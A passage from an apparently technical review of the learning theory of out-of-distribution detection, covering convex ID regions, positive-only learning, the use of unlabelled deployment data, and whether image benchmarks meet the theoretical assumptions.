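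Garov and Chaudhuri also consider convex ID regions, in which the straight line between any two ID inputs stays inside the region. The natural learner accepts the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. In one dimension, this is the interval from the smallest example to the largest. In two dimensions, this learner can fail badly. If 99% of ID inputs lie on the edge of a circle and the rest inside, the hull of any finite sample misses almost all of the edge. Assuming the ID inputs have a density rules this out, because the edge then has probability zero.

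Their results are as follows, where every row also assumes that the supports don't overlap:

| Further assumption | Learner accepts | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| Gap larger than a known τ | Inputs within τ of a training example | Yes | If the ID region's size has a known limit |
| Hölder OOD density | Cells with a training example | Yes | If the ID region's size has a known limit |
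| Hölder ID density | Cells with enough training examples | Yes | If the ID region's size has a known limit |
| Convex ID region, two or more dimensions | – | No | No |
| Convex ID region with an ID density, two or more dimensions | Convex hull of the training examples | Yes | No |

### Learning from positive examples only

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only examples accepted by an unknown target classifier but is evaluated on both accepted and rejected inputs. If accepted inputs are ID and rejected inputs are OOD, this is OOD detection with one ID class, under the realizability assumption that H contains the target classifier.

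An older result is that learners allowed to output a classifier outside H can succeed if and only if the set of all finite intersections of classifiers in H has finite VC dimension. An intersection accepts an input only if all its members do. The learner accepts an input if every classifier in H that fits the training data accepts it, much like the rule of Garov and Chaudhuri.

For intervals, this means accepting the smallest interval that contains the training examples. Any intersection of intervals is an interval or empty, so the VC dimension stays at 2 and detection is learnable. The earlier impossibility result relied on ID inputs at 1 and 3 and OOD inputs at 2, which realizability rules out because any interval containing 1 and 3 also contains 2.

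However, realizability isn't enough for the three scores. Fang and colleagues showed how to build a network whose score is lowest at any chosen input. Scaling up its weights can make it reject that input and accept any finite number of others. Intersections of such detectors can reject any subset of a finite set of inputs, so their VC dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many inputs. Even if some setting of the weights gives a perfect detector, no learner can be sure to find a good one from ID data alone. The density bounds in Theorem 12 avoid this problem because they prevent OOD inputs from concentrating at a few points.

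The 2026 paper's new result is that learners that must output a classifier from H, as in Fang and colleagues' definition, can succeed if and only if H has a finite VC dimension and satisfies "uniform exterior separability". This condition requires that, for any training set, there is a list of classifiers from H that fit it, and that only a small share of them label an input as ID unless the training set forces that input to be ID. The length of the list may depend on how small that share must be, but not on the training set.

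For example, let H contain the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i from 3 upwards. After seeing many 1s and 2s, the learner should ideally accept only those two numbers, but {1, 2} isn't in H. It can instead pick i at random from a long list and accept {1, 2, i}, which makes it unlikely to accept any particular OOD input. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for some other hypothesis spaces, randomised learners succeed and deterministic ones can't.

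They also mention a 2026 method by Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis that works for every H with a finite VC dimension if the unknown distribution meets a mild smoothness condition. Like Theorem 12, it makes up for the missing OOD examples with an added assumption about the distribution.

### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

Inputs that arrive after deployment contain information about P_OOD even if nobody labels them. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs but only 88% of the unlabelled ones. If a share π of the unlabelled inputs are OOD and the ID inputs haven't changed, then

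0.88 = (1 − π) × 0.95 + π × (share of OOD inputs accepted)

so the share of OOD inputs accepted is 0.95 − 0.07/π. This is 25% if π is 10%, and 60% if π is 20%. An upper limit on π therefore gives an upper limit on missed OOD inputs. The calculation works for any fixed score, including MSP and energy, but it only measures how many OOD inputs the detector misses and doesn't make that number small.

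It also needs a lot of data when OOD inputs are rare. At π = 10%, an error of one percentage point in the 88% changes the estimated miss rate by ten points. At π = 1%, the same error changes it by 100 points, which makes the estimate useless.

The assumption that the ID inputs haven't changed is essential because, as in Balachandran's two worlds, unlabelled scores can look the same whether OOD inputs have arrived or the ID scores have drifted. In the example, drift in the ID scores alone could explain the fall from 95% to 88%.

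Researchers have also used unlabelled data to train detectors. According to Fang and colleagues, *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) was the first paper to give PAC guarantees for this kind of problem, and its method needs the test data during training. PQ learning, which Goldwasser and others introduced in 2020, also uses the test inputs and assumes realizability. Du, Fang, Diakonikolas and Li studied the role of unlabelled data in *How does unlabeled data provably help out-of-distribution detection?* (2024).

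Garov and Chaudhuri suggest estimating π from a batch of unlabelled inputs. This also requires an assumption about the OOD inputs, because if some of them could look exactly like ID inputs, the same batch would fit several values of π.

### Do far-OOD images meet these assumptions?

For far-OOD images, the supports often plausibly don't overlap. For example, no CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck is also an MNIST digit. But there are exceptions, such as the images that Zhang and colleagues had to remove from Places365.

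A fixed gap is a stronger assumption, since a single pair of similar images can break it. Fang and colleagues describe far-OOD detection as the case with a gap and give CIFAR-10 against MNIST as an example, but they don't measure the gap. A user would also have to know τ without seeing the OOD data.

Even with a gap, the guarantee may need too many training images. Two colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1, are at most about 55 apart. If τ were 10, the proof would divide the image space into about 10^2390 cells. The bound depends only on the cells that real photographs occupy, which are a tiny fraction of the total. With 50,000 training images, the bound would limit the average ID error to 7.4% if there were 10,000 occupied cells, but it would be useless if there were a million.

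The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images may be larger in feature space than in pixel space. If so, a nearest-neighbour detector should be nearly perfect with enough training data. In the apple leaf experiment, however, such a detector had an AUROC of only 81% on flowers, so either the features had no usable gap or the training set was too small.

The density bounds are much less realistic. They imply that the ID region has probability at least 1/(2b) under μ. If μ is uniform over pixel values, photographs of ten kinds of object have such a small probability that b would have to be astronomically large. If μ instead covers all natural photographs, the OOD inputs would have to include every kind of photograph outside the ID classes. OOD inputs consisting only of house numbers would violate the lower bound.

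Convexity also fails for ordinary images. Averaging the pixels of two dog photographs gives a double exposure, which isn't a normal photograph of a dog.

### Do near-OOD images meet them?

Near-OOD images often violate even the assumption that the supports don't overlap. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain images of vans. Removing such images by hand can fix the overlap in a benchmark, but nobody can do this for the inputs a deployed detector will receive.

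Even without overlap, the images can be very similar. A red pepper can look much like an apple, so any gap between them would be small. The number of cells grows quickly as τ shrinks.

The Hölder condition is more promising in principle because it allows ID and OOD inputs to be arbitrarily close. But it requires the density of one kind to fall gradually to zero near inputs of the other kind. If apples are ID and peppers are OOD, either apples that look almost like peppers or peppers that look almost like apples must be rare, and the way people take photographs doesn't ensure this.

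Realizability is also doubtful. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier with labelled OOD images, and even that couldn't perfectly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, though a nonlinear one might. According to Fang and colleagues, developing a theory of when near-OOD detection is feasible is an open question.
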